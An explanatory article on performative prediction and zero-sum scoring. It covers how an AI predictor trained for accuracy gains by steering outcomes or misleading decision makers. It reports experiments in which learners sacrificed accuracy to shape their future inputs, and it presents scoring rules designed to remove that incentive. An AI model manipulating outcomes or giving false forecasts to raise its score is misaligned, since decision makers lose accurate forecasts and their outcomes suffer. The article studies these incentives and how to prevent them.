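# Zero-sum training against performative bias in learned predictors

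## How training for accuracy can reward influence on the outcome

Zero-sum training is a proposed way to train machine-learning predictors without rewarding them for influencing what they forecast. A predictor here is a trained model, or an idealised agent, that reports probabilities of outcomes. Developers ordinarily reward such a model for accuracy, which works for most purposes. But when people act on a forecast, the forecast can change the outcome, and a predictor can raise its score by making the world easier to predict. Zero-sum training adds a second predictor, the rival, and subtracts the rival's score from the first one's, so that whatever both gain from an easier world cancels out. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) supplied the proofs and the first experiments.

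The problem matters most to researchers who hope to use capable AI systems as oracles, which make forecasts but do not pursue goals autonomously. An oracle loses much of its apparent safety advantage over an autonomous agent if training for accuracy rewards it for steering events.

### Performative prediction and proper scores

A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it estimates that the applicant is likely to default. The higher rate makes default even more likely. Forecasts of traffic, crime and share prices also become performative whenever drivers, police or traders respond to them.

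What a predictor gains from this depends on how its trainers score it. A scoring rule takes a forecast and the outcome that occurred and returns a number, with higher numbers for better forecasts. Suppose the forecast gives probability p_i to outcome i, and outcome i occurs. The log score is

S(p, i) = log p_i

and the quadratic score is

S(p, i) = 2p_i − (p_1² + … + p_n²),

which is the Brier score plus a constant. For a single yes-or-no event, people usually write the Brier score as −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Both rules are strictly proper: if the true distribution is q, and the forecast cannot alter q, the expected score is highest when p equals q and only then. Developers of large language models already depend on the first of them, since the cross-entropy loss in their training is the log score with its sign reversed.

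The guarantee depends on the assumption that the forecast cannot alter q. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), and most work on scoring rules has kept it.

Without that condition, a second property of these rules becomes important. An honest forecaster does not earn the same expected score in every world. Write G(q) for the expected score of an honest report when the true chance of a yes-or-no event is q. On the log score, with natural logarithms,

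G(q) = q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q),

which is −0.693 for a fair coin, −0.325 for an event with a 90% chance, and 0 for a certainty. Every strictly proper rule has a curve of this kind behind it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, build on a theorem by Gneiting and Raftery which states that a rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex function G. The expected score for reporting p when the truth is q is then the height, at q, of the tangent to G at p. A tangent to a bowl-shaped curve touches it at one point and lies below it everywhere else, so a false report always loses to the honest one. But a bowl is not flat. Some worlds pay an honest forecaster more than others, and under the usual symmetric rules the best-paying worlds are those closest to certainty.

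### A worked example

Suppose an event has probability f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p once the forecast p is public. Its probability is 30% if the forecast is 0 and 80% if the forecast is 1. Only a forecast of 0.6 is still correct after publication, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, and it is the standard of honesty when predictions are performative.

| Report p | True chance f(p) | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
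|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.693 | −0.250 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.673 | −0.240 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.653 | −0.230 |
| 0.82 | 0.71 | −0.638 | −0.218 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.655 | −0.210 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | minus infinity | −0.200 |

On the log score, the best report is about 0.82, which raises the true chance from 0.60 to 0.71 but still overstates it. The higher true chance improves the expected score available to an honest forecaster from −0.673 to −0.602. Overstating 0.71 as 0.82 loses about 0.036 of that gain, leaving a net improvement of 0.035. The incentive to overstate is stronger on the Brier score. The expected score for a report p is −0.3 + 0.1p, which rises all the way to p = 1, so the best report is complete certainty, even though the event then fails to happen one time in five.

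It may seem odd that the predictor does not stop at the fixed point, where its forecast is exactly right. The reason lies in the size of the two effects for a small move. Close to the fixed point, the cost of being wrong grows with the square of the error, while the benefit of a more predictable world grows in direct proportion to the move. A small enough exaggeration therefore always pays. In symbols, with g for the slope of G, the expected score changes with the report at the rate

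g′(p) × (f(p) − p) + g(p) × f′(p).

At a fixed point the first term is zero. The second term is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the curve G is level there. In the example the second term equals 0.5 × log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.20, so the predictor can increase its score by raising its report. This departure from honest prediction, which arises because influencing the outcome raises the score, is called performative bias.

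Hudson distinguishes two harms. The first is that outcomes in areas such as inflation, crime and health may shift towards whatever is easy to predict. To take an extreme example, a dead person is much easier to predict than a living one. The second is that the forecasts lose their usefulness for decisions, because they mislead readers who take them at face value.

### How large the error can be

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter this kind of manipulation for yes-or-no events. Oesterheld and colleagues generalized this result. For any strictly proper rule and any interior fixed point (one short of certainty), they construct a world where it is the only fixed point but another report scores higher. They also show that, for f drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the probability that the best-scoring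 report is an interior fixed point is zero, because the second term in the expression above would have to vanish by coincidence.

The same expression yields a limit on the error. Unless the best report is an extreme one, the two terms cancel there, so the gap between report and truth equals g(p) × f′(p) / g′(p). The error is small if the forecast has little influence, or if the scoring curve bends sharply compared with its slope. For the quadratic score and two outcomes, if the true chance moves by at most a fraction L of any change in the forecast, the best report is wrong by at most L/2, or 25 percentage points when L = 0.5. In the paper's simulations, some worlds reach this limit for every L up to 0.5.

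The ceiling depends on the shape of G, so with two outcomes a designer can lower it by choosing a better G. Suppose the slope of G is e^(Kp) for some large K. The ratio of slope to bend is then 1/K everywhere, and the error is at most L/K. In the running example, K = 50 brings the best report down from 0.82 to 0.62, where the true chance is 0.61. But this G rewards accuracy very unevenly. With K = 50, the score penalizes a given small error about four thousand times as heavily when the truth is 2/3 as when it is 1/2, and a model trained on it would learn to forecast well in one region and hardly at all in the other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this level of accuracy has the same defect, and that the defect worsens exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks. With three outcomes, no proper rule can bring the error below a certain minimum, which is proportional to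 the influence when the influence is weak.

To get a sense of typical errors, they also simulated 1,000 random worlds with five outcomes and linear influence, and 948 of the runs finished. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.100, roughly the result of shifting seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs, the distance exceeded 0.138. The simulated worlds are highly simplified, and nobody knows how strongly real forecasts affect events, so the figures show little more than that large errors can arise without a contrived set-up.

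Even a scoring rule that guaranteed honesty would not ensure that a predictor chose the honest forecast with the best outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, meaning that each forecast is accurate if published. The expected log score is −0.325 for both 10% and 90%, and −0.673 for 60%, so a predictor that had to choose among these three forecasts would be indifferent between a safe bank and a probable collapse. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the related point that a forecast can be perfectly calibrated to the probabilities it brings about and still belong to a poor equilibrium, one in which it explains none of the variation in outcomes.

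### Stability and optimality

The machine-learning literature has names for the two kinds of forecast in the example. Perdomo and colleagues consider a model with parameters θ and write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model. The performative risk of θ is its expected loss on D(θ), and a performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ), so retraining on that data returns the same model. In the running example, 0.6 is stable and 0.82 is optimal for the log score. The optimal forecast need not be the most accurate one for the data it brings about. Reporting 0.82 makes the true chance 0.71, and if the chance then stayed fixed, a report of 0.71 would score higher.

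Ordinary retraining leads to the stable point. A modeller who publishes 0.5 observes a frequency of 0.55, publishes that, observes 0.575, and approaches 0.6. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not react too sharply to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. They also show that under similar conditions all stable and optimal models lie near one another. This is reassuring for a designer who cares only about loss, but the remaining distance between stable and optimal models is the performative bias, which matters to a designer who wants honest forecasts.

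Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, measured that distance for yes-or-no events. When the true chance of an event is q, the expected squared error of a forecast p is the forecast's own error, (p − q)², plus the uncertainty in the event, q(1 − q). A forecaster without influence can reduce only the first term, but one with influence can also reduce the second by accepting a little error. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and the published forecast carries a weight of 0.3 in determining the final probability. The honest report is 60%, but their formula gives 67.5% as the report that minimises expected loss, and the true chance then rises to 62.25%. The expected loss falls from 0.2400 to 0.2378, a reduction of less than one per cent, which is enough to make overstating the chance by about five percentage points the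 best policy. When the weight is 0.5 or more, the best policy is to report certainty.

Some of their results favour the performative optimiser. It does better than a naive predictor, which repeats the last observed frequency, when the public reacts against the forecast, as when drivers crowd onto a road that a forecast describes as clear. With the same numbers but the sign of the reaction reversed, the naive predictor reports 60% and the true chance becomes 54%, while the optimiser reports 54.4% and the true chance becomes 55.7%. The optimiser's forecast is still biased, but much less so. Timing also matters. If the modeller updates the model faster than people can respond, a forecaster that optimises its score for a single round reports honestly, since its forecast cannot affect the outcome that determines its score. If it optimises over two rounds, it can do better by distorting the first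 forecast to make the second event more predictable.

### How a model could come to exploit its influence

A predictor could gain from influencing the outcome, but a trained model won't necessarily pursue that gain, because ordinary training doesn't account for the effect of the model's outputs on the data. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss while treating the outcomes as fixed. This is the retraining process described above, which moves toward the honest prediction of 0.6. A programmer can enforce the same treatment with a stop-gradient, an instruction to hold a quantity constant during the update.

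Hudson lists four ways performative bias could still arise. First, a model might search over possible forecasts, by design or as a habit learned in training, and choose among them by expected score; if the model represents its own influence, those expected scores already include each forecast's effect on the world. Second, selection above the level of gradient descent might favour models whose influence happens to help them, for instance when developers copy the best performers and discard the rest, or when firms compete. Third, a model trained only on historical data might generalise the aim of scoring well to a deployment where it has information that people act on its forecasts. Fourth, developers might build powerful models by a process that does not use gradient updates. The second way is the one with experimental evidence, and it does not require a model that represents its own situation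 and optimises for higher scores, as the first and third do.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning system will improve its results by changing its own future inputs. Their first test is a forecasting problem with two random targets that both average zero, so the accurate forecast for each is zero. A forecast above 0.5 for one target removes the randomness from the other at the next step, so a system can make its next task easier by accepting a larger error now. In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point immediately and gains a full point in the next round, but the experimenters set the learning algorithm to value only the present round. A learner that behaves as intended forecasts zero in the first test and defects in the second.

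Plain gradient learners almost always behaved as intended. This changed when the experimenters added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often sacrificed present performance to make later steps easier, although nobody had altered the loss or the reward. Part of the explanation is that the outer selection step is affected by consequences that the inner learner ignores. This cannot be the full explanation, since the effect appeared even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picks up a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated just before and so is now receiving the reward for it.

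To test that idea, they used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, without any selection among copies. The agent settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the experimenters fixed the starting state by hand and planted one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. From an ordinary start, it always learned to defect.

The third experiment simulates a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see return more often. A small neural network learned to predict clicks in 20 trials with selection among 20 copies and 20 trials without selection. Selection made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and moved the audience faster towards a single type of reader. When learners of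 equal accuracy were compared, selection increased this drift only among those that were right more than 60% of the time. Among weaker learners, it reduced the drift. Because the feedback was built into the simulation, the experiment can't show how strongly real recommenders shape their audiences. It does show that changing the training method, while keeping the same measure of success, can lead a learner to use an opportunity for influence that it did not use before.

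As a remedy, the experimenters also tried rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's influence went to a successor. This brought the behaviour close to baseline in the two small tests, except in one setting with ten learners and selection at every step, where cooperation still reached 20%. It did not noticeably reduce the drift in the recommender.

### Language models that forecast real events

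Since 2025 researchers have trained language models directly on the outcomes of real events, which brings the conditions for performative bias closer. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), an early case, describes a model with 14 billion parameters that reads a question about a future event, states one probability, and receives the negative Brier score as its reward. The questions came from the prediction market Polymarket, and the events had already resolved by the time of training. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) also uses resolved events. Its model, restricted to information before a cutoff date, produces pairs of forecasts and learns to prefer the one closer to what happened. In both cases the outcomes were settled before the model made its forecasts, so no forecast could affect them and training could not reward influence.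 This matches the first half of Hudson's third route, in which a model trains on historical data and is then released into a world that responds to its predictions. A good record on resolved questions cannot show how the model would behave after release.

Live training removes that barrier because each forecast comes before its outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026) presents an environment in which a model searches for evidence on open questions, commits to a forecast, and receives its reward once the event resolves. Influence would be rewarded only if someone also read the forecasts and acted on them while training continued. Some developers also train on market prices, which arrive more often than final outcomes but, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes, reflect the traders' errors and herding. A published forecast can probably move a price more easily than the event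 behind it, so training on prices calls for some caution if the model's forecasts ever reach the same market.

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to test directly whether a language model trained to forecast learns to exploit its influence on outcomes. Hudson's experiments do not test this, because they use small networks and deliberately run the gradient through the forecast's effect on the decision. The mathematical argument that accuracy rewards influence is therefore quite secure, but the evidence that learning systems find and use that reward comes from the small simulations of 2020.

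## Why a single predictor cannot be trusted with forecasts for each action

A central bank that reads a forecast of recession may cut interest rates and so prevent the recession. To keep the forecast from influencing its own outcome, the bank could instead ask for one forecast of the chance of recession if it cuts rates and another if it leaves them alone. Each is a conditional prediction, a forecast of the outcome given a particular action.

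Conditional prediction holds fixed the action through which a forecast affects the outcome. Once the bank has cut rates, the chance of a recession is the same whatever number the predictor gave for that case. In the earlier notation, the true chance f no longer varies with the report, so f′ is zero and the term that rewarded exaggeration disappears. This is why Hudson presents conditional prediction as a way to avoid performative bias. The argument assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision maker's action. It fails if investors also read the forecast and sell their shares, or if "cut rates" does not specify the size of the cut.

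*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) traces the idea to the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed in 1999 that traders bet on the outcome of each option open to a decision maker. The decision maker would take the option with the best forecast and cancel the bets on the rest. But forecasts for the rejected options cannot be scored, because nobody observes what would have happened under them.

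### A lie that nobody can check

*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) illustrates the problem with two actions and two outcomes. The good outcome has probability 0.5 under action 1 and 0.25 under action 2. The predictor knows both probabilities and reports a forecast of the good outcome for each action. The decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast, and the predictor receives the log score on that forecast alone.

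| Report for action 1 | Report for action 2 | Action taken | True chance of good outcome | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.562 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.703 |

If the predictor is honest, the decision maker takes action 1, whose outcome is a coin toss and so as hard to predict as possible. If the predictor instead reports 0.2 for action 1, the decision maker takes action 2, which raises the predictor's expected score by 0.131 but halves the decision maker's chance of a good outcome. The expected score gained by changing which action the decision maker takes is called the steering incentive.

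The lie succeeds because it concerns only action 1, which the decision maker rejects, so the predictor is never penalized for understating the better action. The last row of the table shows the opposite lie, in which the predictor overstates how well action 2 will turn out. The decision maker then takes action 2, and the penalty for the inaccurate forecast outweighs the gain from an outcome that is easier to predict. An auditor who compared the predictor's scored forecasts with events would find them perfectly calibrated, since events under action 2 do turn out well a quarter of the time. An honest mistake about action 1 would go undetected for the same reason.

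Other proper scores create the same incentive. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer apply the quadratic score to a choice between a better action that makes m outcomes equally likely and a worse action that is certain to end badly. An honest forecast scores 1/m for the better action and 1 for the worse one. With ten equally likely outcomes, the predictor scores ten times as much when it steers the decision maker to the worse action.

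Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that paying only for improvement on an earlier forecast, as many prediction markets do, replaces one steering incentive with another. In their example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, and the market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that the chance for solar is only 1/3. If the trader reports both beliefs truthfully, the company invests in wind, where the trader has improved nothing and earns nothing. If the trader reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the trader's expected quadratic score is 2/9. The trader therefore gains by steering the company towards the option that the market has misjudged most, whether or not it is the most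 predictable.

### The impossibility theorem

Othman and Sandholm proved that this weakness is general. A decision rule turns forecasts into a choice of action, and their max decision rule always takes the action whose forecast the decision maker likes best. They asked whether any scoring rule could make this decision rule reliable with one predictor. Their standard, quasi-strict properness, requires that the predictor does best only when the decision maker takes the truly best action and receives an honest forecast for it. The predictor may lie about the other actions without lowering its score, but it must not gain by doing so.

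According to the theorem, no symmetric scoring rule meets this standard when combined with the max decision rule. A scoring rule is symmetric if swapping the labels of the actions, or of the outcomes, doesn't change the scores, except in how ties are handled. The log score is symmetric because it depends only on the probability the predictor gave to what happened, whether that was a recovery or a recession.

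The reason is easiest to see with two outcomes and a score that depends only on the forecast for the action taken. The score must be strictly proper to elicit an honest forecast for that action, so the expected score of an honest report is a strictly convex function G(q), where q is the probability of the outcome the decision maker prefers. The score treats all actions alike, so the same G applies to each, and it treats both outcomes alike, so G(q) = G(1 − q). The predictor can steer the decision maker to almost any action by reporting low chances of success for the others, so it chooses the action with the highest G, while the decision maker wants the action with the highest q. These rankings agree for every possible pair of actions only if G increases all the way from q = 0 to q = 1, which the symmetry between outcomes rules out. G is instead lowest at q = 0.5, which is why the predictor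 in the example avoided action 1.

The argument extends to any number of outcomes. If G is strictly convex and does not depend on how the outcomes are labeled, it is lowest when all outcomes are equally likely. So if the best action makes all outcomes equally likely, every action with a less even spread of outcomes gives the predictor a higher expected score.

For Hudson, symmetry is what makes accuracy attractive as a training target. A trainer with a symmetric score needs to know only what happened. An asymmetric score has to give higher rewards for good outcomes than for bad ones, so someone has to decide which outcomes are good and by how much. Specifying human values in this way is a well-known difficulty in AI alignment. With a symmetric score, the decision maker still needs preferences to compare forecasts, but those preferences can stay out of the predictor's reward.

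To avoid the theorem's result, a designer with a single predictor has to give up either symmetry or the rule of always taking the action that looks best.

### Taking every action some of the time

Chen and colleagues take the first way. The decision maker chooses at random, giving each action a some positive probability d_a, and divides the predictor's score by the probability of the action that the draw selects. If s is an ordinary strictly proper score, the predictor receives

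s(p_a, o) / d_a

when the decision maker takes action a and outcome o occurs. An action with a 5% chance is scored one time in twenty, but its score then counts twenty times over. The two factors cancel in expectation, so the predictor expects the sum of its scores for all the actions, as if someone had tested every forecast. The probabilities d_a drop out of that sum, and so does any benefit from changing them.

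Suppose the decision maker in the two-action example takes the better-looking action 95% of the time. The honest predictor's expected score is now −0.693 for action 1 plus −0.562 for action 2, a total of −1.255. Reporting 0.2 for action 1 still makes action 2 the likely choice, but the expected total falls to −1.479. Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who can mark only one question per exam. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to those that are rarely marked, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

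They also prove that the decision maker must give every action a positive probability. If an action has zero probability, every report earns the same expected score under two beliefs that differ only about that action, so no score can make the honest report the unique best choice under both. This requirement has no exceptions for a market with several traders. It has some for a single predictor, but they are of little use, because every forecast that rules out an action has another arbitrarily close to it that gives every action a chance.

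As the decision maker reduces the probability of bad actions, the weights grow without limit, and so does the largest payment it might have to make. Chen and colleagues show that, to stay within a budget, each action's probability must be at least the largest unweighted payment for that action divided by the budget. If that payment is 2 units for each of ten actions and the budget is 100, every action needs a probability of at least 2%, so the best action can have at most 82%.

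A deeper difficulty is that people may not believe the commitment. In their example, a project manager uses forecasts to choose between two software developers, and sometimes has to hire the slower one to keep the forecasts honest. They admit that this is "simply not credible behavior". The commitment becomes much less credible when one of the actions would be a catastrophe. If the predictor expects the decision maker to ignore the random draw in that case, it again expects its forecast to go untested, so it can falsely label any action as catastrophic. Chen and colleagues point out that the decision maker can set the probabilities after reading the forecasts, but the predictor must still believe that none of them will be zero.

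Hudson adds that people often do not know the exact probabilities with which they would choose each action, and the weights depend on those probabilities. In machine learning, small probabilities also require a lot of data, since an action taken once in a million decisions yields only about one scored forecast over that many decisions. With two predictors, Hudson can restrict the random choice to actions the decision maker would accept.

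### Paying for good outcomes

The second solution is to make the predictor's reward depend on how good the outcome is. Othman and Sandholm found such rules for two outcomes, one good and one bad. Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out the general case for a decision maker who maximises expected utility. The predictor recommends an action and makes a forecast for it, the decision maker follows the recommendation, and the reward depends on the forecast and the outcome.

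One of their simplest rules works when utilities are positive. The predictor reports m, the expected utility of the recommended action, and receives

m × y − m²/2

when the outcome has utility y. If the true expected utility is μ, the best report is m = μ, which earns μ²/2 on average. Give the good outcome in the two-action example a utility of 1 and the bad outcome 0. Recommending action 1 then earns 0.125, and recommending action 2 earns only 0.031, so the predictor prefers the action that the decision maker would want.

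The formula can be read as a sale of shares in the decision maker's project. Each share pays the utility obtained, and the price of the next share rises with the number already bought. A predictor whose estimate of the payout is 0.5 buys until the price reaches 0.5, so the size of its purchase reveals its estimate. Owning shares also gives it an incentive to recommend the best action. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper rule for this setting amounts to giving or selling shares on a schedule of this kind.

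These rules can strictly reward honesty about the best action and its expected utility. If the decision maker will privately observe some evidence before acting, the rules can also reward an honest forecast of that evidence. Except in degenerate cases, they can elicit nothing else about the recommended action's outcome, because two forecasts for the action that imply the same expected utility must earn the same expected score. Suppose the recommended action is equally likely to yield a utility of 0 or 100. The predictor could hide the gamble by reporting a 98% chance of 50 and a 1% chance of each extreme, and its expected score would be the same. If the rule rewarded accuracy about the spread of outcomes, recommending some predictable action would score higher than recommending the best one. The rules also don't elicit forecasts for the actions that the predictor does not recommend.

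This restriction depends on what the decision maker wants. Chen and colleagues show that a reward can elicit the preferred action exactly when some suitably smooth convex function of the outcome probabilities represents the decision maker's preferences. If the function is strictly convex, the reward can also elicit the full forecast for that action. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so it meets the first condition but not the second. A person who would rather toss a coin between two prospects than take either one meets neither condition, because a convex function never ranks a mixture above the better of its parts.

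Hudson objects to rewarding predictors for outcomes mainly because the trainer must specify the decision maker's utility. This somewhat overstates the burden, since the rule above needs a rating only for the outcome that occurs, and a person could supply it afterwards. But Hudson also notes that an outcome may alter the decision maker's values or ability to report them honestly. A predictor rewarded according to ratings would benefit from recommending an action that led people to rate a bad result highly. It would also have a stake in what happens in the world, which researchers hoped to avoid by building an oracle. With human advisers, the employer must decide how large a share of the project to give them. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) looks for payments that limit the worst-case regret of an employer who never learns what the advisers'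 information cost them.

Hiring more advisers does not automatically loosen these limits. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* extends its results to any adviser whose private information could still support any conclusion after the others have spoken. The reward must not let such an adviser profit from the project's failure, and it can elicit only the expected utility of the recommended action. The result does not apply when the other advisers' reports already settle which action is best. In one example, the first adviser sometimes knows the best action for certain. The decision maker can then follow that recommendation and pay a second adviser purely for accuracy, because the second adviser cannot change the choice. The result also does not cover two predictors with identical knowledge, which is the case Hudson's proofs start from.

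## The zero-sum score and the proof that it removes the steering incentive

Hudson keeps the symmetric score and the rule of taking the action that looks best, but uses at least two predictors with the same knowledge and rewards each for being more accurate than the others.

### The formula

Suppose n predictors each make a forecast for every action, and the decision maker takes action a. Predictor i then has the expected score

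S_i = s(p_i,a, q_a) − (1/(n − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} s(p_j,a, q_a).

Here p_i,a is predictor i's forecast of the outcome if the decision maker takes action a, and q_a is the true distribution of outcomes under that action. The function s can be any symmetric, strictly proper score for a single predictor, such as the log score, and s(p, q) is the expected score of a forecast p when the true distribution is q. The sum covers every predictor except i, and dividing by n − 1 makes it an average. The trainer does not need to know q_a, because the outcome that occurs is enough to score all the forecasts for action a. With two predictors, the formula is one predictor's score minus the other's.

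The scores always add up to zero because each predictor's accuracy adds to its own score with weight 1 and subtracts from each of the other n − 1 scores with weight 1/(n − 1).

For any given action, the rival's score is a fixed penalty that the predictor cannot change through its own forecast. Subtracting a fixed amount from a strictly proper score leaves the truth as the best report. The predictor can change the penalty only by getting the decision maker to take a different action, which also changes its own score.

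To see why these changes cancel, recall that G(q) is the expected score of an honest forecast when the true distribution is q. A forecast p earns G(q) minus some shortfall d(p, q), which is zero if p is honest and positive otherwise. (For the log score, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.) Substituting this into the formula gives

S_i = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} d(p_j,a, q_a) − d(p_i,a, q_a).

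G, the source of the steering incentive, cancels, which leaves only a comparison of errors. In the two-action example, a predictor working alone would gain 0.131 from a switch to action 2, but an honest predictor with an honest rival has an expected score of zero under either action. For the same reason, a predictor gains nothing by making the world harder to predict for everyone.

The formula also shows how a steering incentive could return. If the rival is wrong about some action, the predictor benefits when the decision maker takes that action. Hudson's main theorem avoids this problem by assuming that all the predictors know the true probabilities.

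### Earlier competitive scoring rules

The same formula appeared twenty years earlier in research on forecasting contests. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) consider several forecasters who each state a probability for an event and then make or receive payments. They centre each forecaster's payment at the average payment to all the others, which rewards the better forecasters while keeping honest reporting the best strategy. They intended it for betting among several parties and for surveys with a fixed budget. Hudson does not cite them and may have derived the formula independently.

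Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, extended the idea to forecasters who stake different amounts. A forecaster who stakes m gets back

m × (1 + own score − average score),

where the score lies between 0 and 1 and the average includes the forecaster's own score and gives more weight to larger stakes. With equal stakes of one unit, the profit is (n − 1)/n times Hudson's score. This factor is needed to ensure that nobody can profit by splitting a stake among several false accounts. Lambert and colleagues also prove that forecasters who report honestly never expect to lose money, judged by their own beliefs. Hudson's proof relies on the same fact.

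A contest with a fixed prize pool can still encourage dishonesty. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* modifies Kilgour and Gerchak's rule to imitate a closed betting tournament in which each forecaster tries to build up wealth and ruin the rest. The modified rule is no longer proper, although near-honesty is an equilibrium under realistic conditions. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* describes competitive forecasters who exaggerate their probabilities and so look overconfident even when they are well calibrated. It also introduces "joint scoring rules", which share business among the forecasters to encourage cooperation and have little in common with Hudson's rules beyond the name. Hudson's score avoids encouraging dishonesty because it is a plain difference between proper scores. A predictor whose only objective was to finish ahead of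 its rival, by any margin, would have different incentives.

A zero-sum payment costs a contest organiser nothing. The forecasters in these contests do not influence the event, so there is no steering incentive to remove. Hudson's contribution was to apply the payment to a setting where the forecasts determine which action the decision maker takes.

### The two-action example with a rival

In the running example, the good outcome has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. Suppose both predictors know this and report 0.25 for action 2. If they disagree about action 1, the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast.

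| First predictor's report for action 1 | Rival's report for action 1 | Action taken | First predictor's expected score | Rival's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 | +0.223 | −0.223 |

Understating action 1 worked for a single predictor, but it fails under the zero-sum score. If only the first predictor understates action 1, the decision maker takes action 1 anyway, and that predictor loses 0.223 for its inaccuracy. If both understate it, the decision maker takes action 2 and both score zero. This outcome is not stable, because either predictor could gain 0.223 by predicting action 1 accurately.

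Hudson's 2025 conference version of the paper adds a medical example. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A predictor that gives a single forecast scores best by reporting exactly 70%, so the patient goes without extra care and will probably die. If the unit instead asks one predictor for conditional forecasts, the predictor truthfully reports a 90% risk without extra care but falsely reports an even higher risk with it. The unit still withholds the care, and the predictor gets a log score of −0.325 instead of −0.500.

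Now suppose an honest rival reports a 20% risk with extra care, while the first predictor reports 95%. If the unit believes the more favourable forecast, it gives the extra care, and the first predictor loses 1.91 for its false forecast.

### The main theorem

The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities for every action and chooses the report with the highest expected score, given what the others report. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no predictor can raise its expected score by changing only its own report. The decision maker needs only a complete and transitive ranking of the possible distributions of outcomes. Hudson also assumes that the decision maker breaks all ties in some fixed way, so that no two distributions rank equally.

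The decision maker follows the optimistic-max rule. For each action, it considers only the most favourable forecast and then takes the action whose most favourable forecast ranks highest. (The conference version calls this property "independent from suboptimal alternatives".)

The theorem is that, with two or more predictors, this rule and the zero-sum score are together quasi-strictly proper. This means it is an equilibrium for every predictor to be honest, every equilibrium leads to the best action with an honest forecast for it, and no predictor gains by lying about the other actions. Othman and Sandholm proved that this standard cannot be met with a single predictor and a symmetric score.

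Universal honesty is an equilibrium. If all the other predictors are honest, one predictor's expected score is the negative of its own shortfall, whatever action the decision maker takes. The most it can expect is zero, which it gets by being honest.

The harder part is to rule out equilibria with a bad action. The proof starts with a lemma that every predictor's expected score is zero in any equilibrium. A predictor that is honest about every action has an expected score of at least zero, because its shortfall is zero and no rival's can be smaller. In equilibrium, each predictor must therefore have an expected score of at least zero, or it would switch to honesty. Because the scores add up to zero, no predictor's expected score can be higher than that. So it is enough to show that in any equilibrium with a bad action, some predictor could get a positive expected score.

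Suppose a predictor reports that some action is better than the best action really is. The decision maker then takes an action with such a forecast, which must be false because no action is that good. Any other predictor can report the truth about this action without changing the decision, because the decision maker still relies on the exaggerated forecast. That predictor is then more accurate than the one that exaggerated, so its expected score is positive, which the lemma rules out in equilibrium. In the example, both predictors might report 0.51 for action 2. Either could gain 0.141 by correcting its forecast to 0.25, because the decision maker would still rely on the other's 0.51.

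In equilibrium, therefore, no forecast can make an action look better than the best action really is. If one predictor makes the best action look worse than it is and another reports the truth about it, the decision maker takes that action, since no forecast for any other action looks better. The honest predictor again has a positive expected score, gained from the one that understated the action. So in equilibrium every predictor reports the truth about the best action, and the decision maker takes it.

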